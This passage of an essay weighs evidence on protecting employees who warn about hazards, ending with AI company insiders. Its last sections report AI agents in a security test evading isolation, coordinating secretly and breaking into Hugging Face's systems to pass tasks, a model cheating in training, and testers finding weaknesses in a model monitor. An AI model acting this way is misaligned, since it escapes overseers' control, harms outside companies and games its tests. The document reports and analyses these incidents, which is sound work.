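When any report brought protection, false reports rose so much that only 58% of reports concerned a guilty employer, compared with 71% without protection. Prosecutors trusted reports less and investigated fewer of them, which outweighed the benefit of the extra true reports. Multiplying the rates in the table suggests that about 71% of guilty employers with weak employees were both reported and investigated without protection, and only about 63% with it. For guilty employers with strong employees, the figures were about 60% and 58%. Protection did not reduce lawbreaking either. In the published article, which has the same main title, Mechtenberg and colleagues (2020) conclude that the gains they had predicted in detection and deterrence did not appear,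 mainly because prosecutors became less willing to investigate.

This is evidence for the employers' fear, but it concerns dishonesty, not differences of judgment. The employees in the laboratory knew whether their employer was guilty, so every false report was a lie. An engineer who honestly overestimates a danger is more like Pierce, who believed what she wrote, than like a participant who accuses an innocent employer to keep a job.

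The participants also had no way to support their reports. A report consisted only of a yes, and the rules treated every report as reasonable. Under a real reasonable-belief standard, an employee may have to justify a warning to a judge, who can reject a weak explanation. An engineer can also attach test results for a regulator to check before opening an investigation. These checks should discourage invented warnings, though a clever employee may still find a plausible worry in any complicated product.

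Reports without supporting evidence could become nearly worthless when hazards are rare. Suppose weak employees in the invented company reported 97% of the 20 hazardous projects and 81% of the 980 safe ones, as in the laboratory. They would report about 19 hazardous projects and 794 safe ones. A report would therefore raise the chance of a hazard from 2% to only 2.4%, and an inquiry would cost more than it saved.

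Protecting only confirmed reports worked best in the laboratory, but Mechtenberg and colleagues don't recommend it as a policy because real investigations can take years and can miss the truth. They cite a German geriatric nurse who had correctly reported her employer. Several German courts upheld her dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights ruled in her favor. When the researchers let investigations miss 30% of offenses, lawbreaking rose from 20% to 32% among employers with weak employees and from 46% to 65% among other employers.

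A rule based on confirmation would work even less well in a case like Pierce's. No investigation in 1975 could have settled whether saccharin was safe, so she would have had to wait years to learn whether the law protected her.

Some employees made false reports even though they were in little danger of dismissal. Of the 44 participants who played a strong employee with an innocent employer, 16 never made a false report and 10 always did. Those 10 were more risk-averse on average, and may have used the reports as insurance against dismissal. If so, a general just-cause rule might reduce false warnings from strong employees, who would no longer need the protection that reporting gives. It would do less to discourage weak employees, whom the firm could still dismiss for poor work.

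### Responding to reports that nobody can verify

Prosecutors in the experiment could learn the truth by investigating, but Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, study how an authority should use reports it cannot verify. In their model, a monitor observes someone who may misbehave and who threatens to retaliate against the monitor if the authority intervenes. They find that an authority that responds too readily to reports will stop receiving them.

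If an agency inspects a firm only after an employee complains, the firm can infer from an inspection that someone complained. If few people knew of the problem, it can also guess who. The firm can therefore threaten to punish the people who knew whenever inspectors arrive. This threat is easy for the firm to sustain because it keeps employees quiet, so the firm rarely has to carry it out.

The agency can reduce this threat by making an inspection weaker evidence of a complaint. It might, for example, inspect 30% of the firms that draw a complaint and 10% of the rest, chosen at random. If 100 firms in 1,000 draw complaints, it will inspect 30 of those and 90 others. Only a quarter of inspections then follow a complaint, so a firm that punished its staff after every inspection would usually punish people who had said nothing. But the agency would also ignore 70% of complaints, including some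 that are true.

An earlier version, Chassang and Padró i Miquel's *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (2014), suggests how to reduce that drawback over time. The authority should first get people to complain, and then enforce the law more heavily without making its interventions reveal more about who complained. In the example, the agency could later inspect 90% of firms with complaints and 30% of those without. A quarter of its inspections would still follow a complaint. If complaints then fell, it would more likely be because firms were behaving better, since employees would be no easier to identify than before. This lets an authority put bounds on its estimate of how much misconduct there is, even if it can't verify any single report and some people have reasons to lie.

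A policy like this also partly addresses the worry about individual judgment, because no single report is sure to trigger an inspection. But it can only protect people who report outside the firm. Pasquale knew who had written the memo about saccharin. A company could partly copy the idea by having outside experts review some projects at random, so that a review would not by itself reveal that anyone had objected.

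### What happens to real reports

Companies record how often internal investigations confirm employees' reports. NAVEX's *2025 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2025) gives a substantiation rate of 46%, based on 2.15 million reports from more than 4,000 organizations. NAVEX sells the systems that many employers use to collect such reports. The rate fell slightly in 2025, according to NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Executive Summary* (2026).

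A rate near one half is much better than the 25% in the invented example, but the two aren't comparable. Employees use these systems for all sorts of complaints, many of them about past conduct that a company rule forbids. An investigator can more easily establish whether a manager insulted someone than whether a product is too dangerous to sell.

The share of reports that investigators confirm also varies with the kind of complaint. They confirmed only 18% of retaliation reports in 2024, according to JD Supra's *Signals Show Heightened Stress on Workplace Cultures*. The rate was 32% for organizations in Europe and 17% for those in North America. Employees in Europe are unlikely to be nearly twice as truthful about retaliation, so the gap probably comes more from differences in the law or in how companies investigate. An employer's motive is hard to prove, and the investigator often works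 for the employer.

Figures for reports to governments depend on which stage is counted. Germany's federal office for external reports received 2,212 in its first 18 months, according to Whistleblowing Monitor's *Empirical Study Reveals Limited Enforcement Impact for Federal External Whistleblowing Office*. Its staff initially thought that 63% might involve a punishable offense. They passed 342 cases to other authorities, including 108 to public prosecutors, and none had led to a prosecution or a sanction by the end of 2024. Some of those cases may have needed more time, and the rules for transferring reports were unclear.

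An investigator may fail to substantiate a report because a witness won't talk, documents are missing or an anonymous employee can't answer questions. If the hazard is lawful, an investigator who looks for broken rules may find that the report is entirely accurate and still close the case, because the company broke no rule.

Waiting to see whether a disaster happens may not settle the matter either. If ten engineers each correctly warn that a different product has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, about nine of them will see no disaster and look like alarmists. It would be fairer to check whether the evidence supported each estimate when the engineer made it. A judge does something close to this under a reasonable-belief standard, but may struggle to say whether 10% was a better estimate than 1%.

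### Famous whistleblowers

Nearly all of the best-known whistleblowers were right, which can make it seem that employees who raise alarms are usually right. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower support group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Organizations retaliated in at least 57% of them, and at least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have acted partly for moral reasons.

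The sample can't show how often warnings are correct because, as Beri and Baker say, it includes only successful ones. In the invented company, one employee made 16 correct objections and 49 mistaken ones. A list of notable whistleblowers would draw only on the 16, so every objector on it would look like a good judge of danger. Such lists also leave out many people who were right. Some gave up after managers ignored them, and others persuaded their managers to fix the problem before anyone was hurt, which seldom makes the news.

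Beri and Baker tried to reduce the bias by looking at colleagues who knew of the same wrongdoing but kept quiet, and by comparing their results with studies of less famous cases. These checks help explain why people speak up, but they provide little information about how many warnings are mistaken. The Securities and Exchange Commission received about 25,000 tips in fiscal year 2024 and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers. A tip can be accurate without earning an award, but very few of the people who submit tips will ever appear on a list of whistleblowers.

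The cases also differ from disputes like Pierce's in the quality of the evidence. At least 90% of the whistleblowers understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing they reported, most often fraud or a safety violation. Pierce's objection, by contrast, was based on a scientific controversy and a professional oath.

At least a third of the successful whistleblowers in the sample seemed to hold a grudge, so an employer who finds that an objector is bitter has not shown that the objection is wrong. But the sample includes no failed warnings for comparison, so we can't tell from it whether people with grudges are mistaken more often than others.

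## Does protection bring out warnings and reduce harm, and what does it cost?

Researchers compare places or periods with different rules to learn whether protecting more people would bring out more warnings or prevent more harm, since famous cases can't show this. The public policy exception is well suited to such comparisons because most state courts adopted it one by one over about two decades.

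### Workplace injuries and the public policy exception

In 1970 California was the only state with the exception. Fifteen states had it by 1980 and 42 by 1990, and over the same period courts extended it to whistleblowers and to workers who claimed compensation for an injury. Johnson and colleagues used this gradual spread to test whether the exception made workplaces safer.

Protecting workers from being fired for claiming compensation or reporting hazards could have either reduced or increased injuries. An employer usually pays higher insurance premiums after its workers claim compensation, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can fine it for hazards that workers report. An employer that can fire people for claiming or complaining avoids some of these costs, so it has less reason to prevent injuries. But workers who can claim compensation without risking their jobs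 might take less care.

The researchers used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in injuries in states that adopted the exception with the change over the same years in states that did not. If injuries fell by 20% in an adopting state and by 8% elsewhere, for example, the exception would get credit for a fall of about 13%. In its simplest form, the equation is

ln *y* = *βP* + *s* + *t* + *e*

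where *y* is a state's injury rate in a given year and *P* is 1 if the state has adopted the exception and 0 if it hasn't. The term *s* captures lasting differences between states, *t* captures changes that affect every state in the same year, and *e* is everything else. The estimate of *β* was −0.137, which means 12.8% fewer injuries.

Johnson and colleagues measured injuries by counting the inspections that OSHA must make after an accident kills a worker or puts at least three in the hospital. They also counted deaths at work in records that the National Safety Council had collected from the states. Overall, they estimated that injury rates fell by 11–13%.

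Johnson and colleagues found no sign that the adopting states had already been getting safer faster than the others, which would have made this design misleading. Injuries fell in the year of adoption, fell further the next year and stayed lower for at least five years. Deaths from accidents outside work did not change. With the fullest set of controls, the estimate was still about 11%, though the margin of error then just included zero.

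They calculate that the exception explains only about 14% of the fall in the rate of fatal injuries between 1980 and 1994. The share of workers in states with the exception rose by 45 percentage points over those years. Multiplying this by a 12.4% reduction gives a fall of 5.6%, compared with an actual fall of 41%.

Injuries fell the most at unionized workplaces, by about 20%. At workplaces without a union, the simplest estimate was a fall of about 12%, but this could have been chance, and it shrank almost to nothing with more controls. The larger fall at unionized workplaces is surprising because many union contracts already forbid dismissal without just cause. Johnson and colleagues think unions told workers about their rights and helped them file claims. If so, a right to sue may do little for people who have nobody to help them use it, as is true of most private-sector workers today.

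The size of the penalty also mattered. Under the public policy exception, a worker can usually sue for punitive damages, which are meant to punish the employer and can far exceed the worker's lost pay. Many states also passed anti-retaliation statutes, mostly with smaller remedies. Statutes protecting compensation claims had no measurable effect on injuries. Statutes protecting whistleblowers reduced injuries by about 8% in the simplest comparison, but this result changed with the choice of controls. Johnson and colleagues write in the published version that statutes improved safety only when employers faced strong enough penalties. A law that protected warnings but offered only back pay might therefore do little to improve safety.

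This is good evidence that limiting retaliation can prevent injuries, but it doesn't cover warnings about lawful hazards to strangers. The exception protected compensation claims and whistleblowing together, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from warnings. It also covered only acts that an established public policy protected. And the people at risk were the workers themselves. A worker who reports a dangerous machine may be the next person it injures, and so has much more personal reason to speak than an engineer who fears that a chatbot will help a stranger build a weapon.

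Employers' incentives differ too. The exception probably worked by making injuries more expensive for employers, through premiums and fines. A lawful hazard to strangers doesn't raise premiums or bring fines, so a firm would change its plans after a protected warning only if it feared lawsuits or bad publicity.

### What makes workers more willing to complain

Johnson and colleagues observed injuries but didn't observe workers deciding whether to speak up. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, came closer to observing that decision by studying large increases in unemployment benefits. With higher benefits, workers lose less money if they lose their jobs, but they gain no new right against retaliation or reward for reporting.

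After these increases, workers filed more safety complaints with the regulator, and violations and penalties also rose. The effects were concentrated in firms where Heese and Pérez-Cavazos thought retaliation was more likely because employee relations, internal controls or monitoring were weak. This is strong evidence that fear of losing pay keeps some people quiet, something Estlund had to assume in 1995.

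The rise in violations also bears on the fear that workers will make baseless complaints once complaining is safer. Violations would probably not have risen if nearly all the extra complaints had been baseless. Still, the extra complaints may have been less accurate on average than the earlier ones, since violations can rise even if inspectors confirm a smaller share of complaints.

Workers also need to know where to complain and to believe that someone will act. OSHA issues press releases about violations when the penalty exceeds a threshold. In *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Leonelli (2025) studied 554 of these press releases from 2003 to 2023. They compared counties where OSHA had publicized a violation with counties in the same state where the penalty was too small for a press release. After a press release, tips about nearby workplaces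 in the same industry rose by about 15%, and the effect lasted about six months.

The extra tips were useful. Inspections rose by about 14% and violations found by about 21%, and injury rates were lower over the next two years. But the increase in tips was concentrated in states with high rates of union membership, where Heese and Leonelli expected workers to be less afraid of retaliation. Unions may also have spread the news. Publicity alone did not seem to be enough where union membership was low. Anonymity may not reassure people either. In an earlier survey by Leonelli, 59% of respondents thought their identity would become known even if they reported anonymously.

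An employer might promise not to retaliate in order to reassure its staff. According to the American Accounting Association, an experiment in one of its journals suggests that such explicit promises have the opposite of the intended effect, perhaps because they remind people of a danger they had not been thinking about. This is weak evidence against anti-retaliation statutes, because an employer's promise differs from a right that a court will enforce, but it raises doubts about whether a company's own policy can replace those statutes.

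Some people fear a lawsuit more than dismissal. Many states have passed anti-SLAPP laws, which help people defeat lawsuits meant to punish them for speaking about public matters (SLAPP stands for "strategic lawsuit against public participation"). *Safe to Talk, Safe to Work* (Bozos, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared workplaces of the same firm in states with and without such laws. Injury rates fell in the states that adopted one, and fell more where the law was stronger and where communities put more pressure on firms' reputations.

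This study is more relevant to external disclosure than the others, since anti-SLAPP laws mainly help people who speak in public. But these laws protect residents, customers and journalists as well as employees, and they don't generally stop a firm from firing anyone, so the improvement may be due more to outsiders' criticism than to employees' warnings.

### Who exposes fraud, and what happens to them

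Financial fraud is less closely related to physical danger, but court records and news reports make it easier to trace the people who exposed it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, using about 800 news articles on each. Employees were the first to expose 17% of them, industry regulators and the media 13% each, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 7%.

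The figure for employees may be too low. The researchers looked for whoever first set the exposure in motion, so they credited the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, with exposing Enron. If an employee had secretly tipped off a journalist, they might have credited the journalist. They also could not count frauds that nobody exposed. Even so, most frauds came to light through someone other than an employee, so employees are one important kind of monitor among several.

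More than a third of the employees who exposed fraud concealed their identity. Of those whose names were known, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. This group had only about 17 people, but a much larger study found a similar rate of retaliation.

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) studied employees who had sued for rewards under the False Claims Act. According to the employees' accounts in their lawsuits, the firm retaliated in 79% of cases. More than a third said the firm had fired them, and about 16% reported harassment. In most cases the firm had ignored the problem they raised, and it opened an internal investigation in only 6%.

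These rates are probably higher than the rates among all employees who raise a concern. An employee whose manager listens and fixes the problem seldom has a reason to sue, so people with good experiences are largely missing from the data.

These whistleblowers' later careers were better than stories of ruined lives suggest. Among 89 whose careers the researchers could trace online, the average person found a new job within about a year, and for 52% that job was at least as good as the old one. Whistleblowers' annual incomes were about $5,500 to $6,500 lower than those of similar colleagues one, five and ten years later. Dey and colleagues add in their summary of the research that rank-and-file employees bore most of this cost, while managers lost little.

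The income figures are rough because they are based on the median income of each person's neighborhood. Someone who took a large pay cut but stayed in the same house would appear to have lost nothing. A loss of $6,500 a year for ten years comes to $65,000, well below the $300,000 that dismissal cost the silent engineer in the invented example. But many of these whistleblowers kept their jobs, and most earned less than an engineer at a technology company.

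Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had any effect. Excluding frauds that companies revealed themselves, the share exposed by employees fell from 18% before the Act to 13% after it. They point to harms that job protection does not prevent, such as ostracism, which Rapp also describes.

This is weaker evidence against protection than it looks, because employees' share can fall even if they expose as many frauds as before. The auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% over the same period. If employees had exposed 18 of 100 frauds before the Act and 18 after it, while the number exposed by auditors rose from 6 to 30 and the number exposed by everyone else stayed the same, the auditors' share would have risen to 24% and the employees' share fallen to about 15%. The data also ended only two years after the Act passed.

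### Rewards and protection

Some of the most favorable results come from programs that also pay whistleblowers, so they are a poor guide to what protection alone would do. *The deterrent effect of the SEC Whistleblower Program* (Wiedman and Zhu, 2023) reports the pattern that Van Loo relies on: after the SEC's program began, firms improved their internal channels and fraud fell. But the program combined better protection with large payments, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Corporate Whistleblower Laws Deter Accounting Fraud?* points out.

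Other research suggests that much of the effect came from the financial rewards. In a University of Chicago thesis, Lee studied state laws that reward people for reporting fraud affecting a state's pension investments. Exposure to these laws reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7%. When the SEC's program began, fraud fell more among firms not already exposed to the state laws.

In health care, the government pays many of the bills, so whistleblowers can often claim a reward. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries. Weak lawsuits were no more common in health care, so the rewards did not seem to attract many baseless accusations.

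Dey and colleagues tested the effect of larger rewards more directly, using three appeals court decisions that made False Claims Act suits more profitable in some parts of the country. Whistleblowers there filed 6.9% more suits. The Justice Department spent longer investigating each suit, and the share that ended in a settlement rose by about 3%. Whistleblowers were no less likely to have raised the problem inside the firm first. Dey and colleagues estimate that a whistleblower under the Act could expect a reward of about $140,000, which more than covers the average loss of income.

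A warning about a lawful hazard usually earns no reward, so the studies of injuries and unemployment benefits are more relevant than evidence from the SEC's program.

Rewards can't simply replace protection either. *Whistleblowing on Fraud for Pay* studied how willing adults say they are to report fraud inside an organization. When the threat of retaliation was low, money increased people's trust in the organization and their willingness to report. When the threat was high, money had no significant effect on trust. People may not do what they say they would, but the result suggests that a company known for punishing critics can't easily buy warnings from its staff.

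### Jobs and innovation

If protection made firms harder to manage, employers might hire fewer people. Autor and colleagues used monthly data from 1978 to 1999 to compare employment in states that did and did not adopt each of the three main exceptions to at-will employment. The table gives their estimates after allowing for regional trends, with 95% ranges calculated from their standard errors.

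| Exception | What it forbids | Change in employment | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied contract | Breaking an implied promise of job security | −1.6% | −2.5% to −0.7% |
| Public policy | Dismissal for an act that public policy protects | −0.1% | −1.2% to +1.1% |
| Good faith | Dismissal in bad faith, for example to avoid paying a commission | −0.6% | −2.4% to +1.1% |

Only the implied-contract exception had a clear effect, reducing employment by 0.8% to 1.7% across several versions of the analysis. The reduction was largest at first among women, younger workers and less-educated workers, but later it was larger among older and more-educated workers. None of the exceptions had a significant effect on wages.

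Autor and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each exception restricts employers. A court that finds an implied promise in a company's handbook may require good cause for every dismissal there. The public policy exception forbids only a few reasons for dismissal, and courts read it narrowly.

These results suggest that a law limited to warnings about danger would eliminate fewer jobs than a general just-cause rule. But it might still eliminate some, since the range for the public policy exception includes a loss of about 1% of jobs, or 40,000 in a state with four million. A law that covered lawful hazards would also go further than the exception, and employers couldn't check existing statutes to see which warnings it protected. Autor and colleagues think this kind of uncertainty probably added to the cost of the implied-contract exception.

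*Wrongful Discharge Laws and Innovation* (Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian, 2014) found that limits on dismissal increased innovation and the creation of new firms. Patents rose by 12.2% and citations to them by 18.8%. The paper's explanation is that employees work harder on a risky idea if the firm can't fire them once the idea succeeds and keep the profits for itself. These results are relevant because defenders of at-will employment might worry that a protected critic could hold back innovation by slowing down a risky project.

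The good-faith exception seems to have been especially important here. Acharya and colleagues report that its effect was significant only in industries that innovate heavily. This counts against the idea that every limit on dismissal makes inventive firms less productive. But their theory assumes inventors who want their projects to succeed, so the results don't show how a firm would fare if it had to keep an engineer who wanted to delay a project.

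### The two sides' claims

Evidence now supports the advocates' claim that fear of dismissal suppresses warnings. Workers complained more when losing a job cost them less, and the extra complaints seem to have included genuine violations. There is also good evidence that protection can reduce injuries, at least where unions help workers use it or where employers face large penalties. An engineer without a union, in a state whose statute offers only modest damages, has less reason to expect the same benefit.

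Defenders of employer discretion have less evidence for their claim that protection does harm. Researchers have found no clear loss of jobs from the public policy exception, although courts have kept it so narrow that a large loss would be surprising. People in the laboratory did make many false reports, as defenders fear, when any report brought protection, but studies of real complaints and lawsuits have found little sign of this. However, those complaints and lawsuits allege violations that investigators can check, and a warning about a lawful hazard would be harder to check.

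Defenders of employer discretion stress disruption inside the firm most, and none of these studies measured it. A team might lose a month to an argument over a mistaken warning without any visible effect on a state's employment or patents. The lack of measured harm is therefore weak evidence that managers would find protected critics easy to work with.

The best test would be to study a law that already protects warnings about lawful dangers, such as New York's or Maine's. But the method that Johnson and colleagues used would be hard to copy, because a workplace injury happens in the state whose law protects the worker, while a product designed in New York may injure people anywhere. Researchers would have to follow firms and their products instead, for example by checking whether companies with engineers in New York began to delay or recall dangerous products more often than similar companies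 elsewhere.

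## What insiders at frontier AI companies know, and who else could find it out

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They can train a model, use it and shut it down without anyone outside learning that it existed, whereas a safety inspector can find an unguarded machine by walking through a factory. Their employees may be the only people able to warn of a danger, and the danger may not involve breaking any law. How much the public needs their warnings depends on what they know and whether anyone else could find it out.

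### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies know a lot about the abilities, safeguards and risks of their systems, but have little obligation to tell governments and none to tell the public. They argued that employees could disclose this information, but that broad confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. They also considered ordinary whistleblower law inadequate because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

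The signatories asked companies not to use contracts to stop people from criticizing them over risks, and to give employees an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. They also wanted employees to be free to discuss risks in public as long as they protected trade secrets. They asked companies not to retaliate against anyone who disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. This last request resembles Bok's view that employees should normally try internal channels before going outside.

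One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had resigned from OpenAI that spring. The company asked him to sign an agreement never to disparage it, and he stood to lose shares he had already earned if he didn't. He refused, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the news site Vox reported on these agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, and it released most former employees from the non-disparagement clause. A ban on firing critics would not have helped Kokotajlo, because he had already left.

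More employees have spoken publicly since 2024, and more of them use their names. *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement by employees of frontier AI companies, had 1,134 signatures by July 28, 2026, according to a copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026). Of the signers, 24% withheld their names, compared with almost half in 2024, when every signatory who still worked at OpenAI was anonymous. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that AI could end humanity. He left two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Important staff who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing toward catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

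California's SB 53 now protects some AI employees who report serious dangers. But OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 reopened the question of how much criticism a company will tolerate.

### What employees see first

Employees may be the first to learn what unreleased models a company has, how it uses them internally and how they perform in tests. They may also be the first to know when something goes wrong or when the company departs from its published safety commitments.

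OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes several research models that the company began training in May and June 2026 and did not intend to release. One of them later drove an attack on another company. OpenAI called that model a "pre-release model" in its first public statement about the attack, then described it as internal-only a month later. The public had to rely on the company for both descriptions.

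A company can also use a model internally before outsiders hear of it. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* quotes Dave Kasten, who follows AI policy, as saying that Anthropic had released its model Mythos internally about a month before the US government knew about it. If a model interfered with the company's systems during such a period, only employees could notice.

Test results can contain warnings that nobody outside the company would recognize. One of OpenAI's tests, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been correctly solved by any of its models before the attack, and some of these were impossible. Agents that couldn't solve a task tended to try riskier ways to pass, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another before and during the attack were among the 198. Staff who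 ran the test could have known about the unsolved tasks in advance, but they would also have had to guess why those tasks mattered.

Outsiders can sometimes easily see when a company departs from a published commitment. Anthropic removed from its charter a pledge to stop developing its models if it failed to control their risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Anyone could compare the old text with the new one. Employees have a bigger advantage when a company breaks a promise it hasn't withdrawn. For example, Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied this, then later confirmed it.

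AI companies also hold a lot of information that no employee has read. OpenAI had the records of one training run for weeks before it noticed that the model had tried increasingly elaborate ways to cheat during training. It found the pattern only when it went back over the records with improved monitoring tools and the benefit of hindsight. Unlike an engineer who sees a blood analyzer fail in testing, an engineer who trains a model may have millions of records to check, and may know little more about most of them than an outsider does.

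### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym on several AI models working as agents, meaning that they could take many steps on a computer without human direction. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. They got around these controls, left messages for each other on a shared internal service, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for ways to pass the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI systems, counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

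A technical report by OpenAI gives most of the dates below.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training leave each other messages and reach the internet | An internal team at OpenAI saw some of this |
| June 27 | After an alert, staff find agents using a message board during a test | On-call staff, who advised that the test could continue |
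| July 5 | OpenAI discovers that agents have taken control of an internal service | Security staff, but the leaders of the response did not know about the message board |
| July 8–13 | After testing resumes, agents set up a new message board and break into Hugging Face | OpenAI had not noticed |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a security breach | The public, but not who was responsible |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the breach to its own agents | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
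| July 21 | OpenAI announces its part in the breach | Everyone |

OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face partly by accident. After a separate alert on July 19, its staff found some Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so because an attacker had used them. Willison (2026) recounts this in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, drawing on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August.

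Other companies soon reported their own incidents. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. Meta confirmed a similar case, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and Google confirmed one too, according to the Indian Express article *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). UK government testers reported another case involving Claude. None of these accounts credits a whistleblower.

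### Whether a warning would have helped

People at OpenAI saw important signs of the problem about six weeks before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

A warning to the right person inside the company might therefore have prevented the attack. If the leaders who handled the July 5 incident had known that agents were sharing their discoveries with each other, they might have kept the tests paused until they could stop the sharing. Instead, testing resumed two days later. A longer pause in one evaluation would have disrupted OpenAI's work much less than its later halt to all training of the main model involved.

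But fear of dismissal may have had little to do with the failure. The on-call staff in June knew about the message board and thought the test could go on. The team that saw agents communicating in May may also have thought it was only a curiosity. Legal protection doesn't help if the people who know the facts see no reason to report them. As at Wells Fargo, nobody connected what different employees had seen. Requiring staff to report such events to one central team would probably have helped more than giving them a right to sue.

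Whistleblower protection would have mattered more if someone had disagreed with the on-call staff and kept raising the concern. The hazard probably involved no violation of law, since most of the agents' known activity was inside OpenAI's own systems, so California's general whistleblower statute might not have covered the warning. A manager could also have dismissed the warning as an exaggerated reaction to odd behavior in a test.

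An employee who went outside the company in early July would also have struggled to say who was in danger. OpenAI later found that agents had used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, though it has not connected this to the July attack. An employee who knew about the credentials at the time could have warned Hugging Face directly. Without that knowledge, the employee could have warned only that agents had escaped their isolation and might do something worse. A regulator could have investigated that warning, but Hugging Face could hardly have acted on it.

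After the attack, the public would have learned almost nothing new from a leak. Hugging Face announced the breach, and nobody at OpenAI knew who was responsible until July 20, the day before OpenAI told the public. OpenAI would also have had trouble hiding its role, because Hugging Face's investigation had found OpenAI's name.

Hugging Face could report the breach because it was the victim. No outside company could have reported what agents did inside OpenAI, where they gained full control of a group of research computers between July 13 and 19. The public knows about this because OpenAI chose to disclose it, and Platformer notes that the company did not have to publish so much detail. An insider's warning is likely to be most valuable for incidents like this one, where the danger has not yet reached anyone outside the company.

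### Why two researchers left

Joe Benton led a safety research team at Anthropic, and Josh Engels worked on AI safety at Google. In September 2026 they explained why they were leaving to join METR, where they would investigate cases of AI systems straying from people's instructions or intentions. Both warned that AI was advancing faster than the safeguards and public oversight meant to control it, and wanted more openness about incidents, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026).

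In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that the most advanced AI is "invisible to everyone outside the companies" and that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. Benton thinks luck is part of the reason Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

Much of the essay is opinion, as Coxon's warning was. Benton reports, for example, that Evan Hubinger, who used to manage Benton at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. The public can learn something from how worried the people who build these systems are. But outsiders cannot check the figure, and Hubinger's colleagues may disagree about it even if they have seen the same evidence.

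According to Benton, competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. Many safety researchers feel that if their company stopped, less careful people would take its place. If managers reason the same way, a company may release or keep training a model that its own leaders consider too dangerous, because they expect a rival to build one anyway. Its decision to go ahead would then be weak evidence that an employee who objects has misjudged the danger.

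Benton wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, report accidents and near misses under stricter rules, and write safety plans that meet minimum standards and are independently assessed. The essay does not propose stronger protection for employees. Benton's measures would make the public less dependent on employees who are willing to speak, but companies would still supply most of the information, and someone would have to notice if they left anything out.

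### Companies and outside auditors

Defenders of employer discretion can point out that companies already publish findings that embarrass them. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had told Claude models they were in a simulation when, because of a mistake, they were connected to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic faulted the models as well as the mistake, judging that they had behaved badly by discounting evidence that the systems around them were real. It found no sign that the models had tried to hide what they did.

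OpenAI likewise revealed that its on-call staff had let the June test continue, which outsiders would have found very hard to discover. These points favor voluntary disclosure. But both companies were describing incidents that had affected outsiders, who might have discovered them anyway, and they published when the press and legislators were already asking questions. We can't tell from the disclosed incidents how many others companies kept to themselves.

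Outside investigators can find some of those incidents, and they sometimes notice problems that a company's own staff have missed. METR documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies in a report on early 2026, according to The Decoder, and has asked companies to log such incidents and open the most serious to deeper investigation. Separately, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to watch for misbehavior by its models. METR says they found several new weaknesses.

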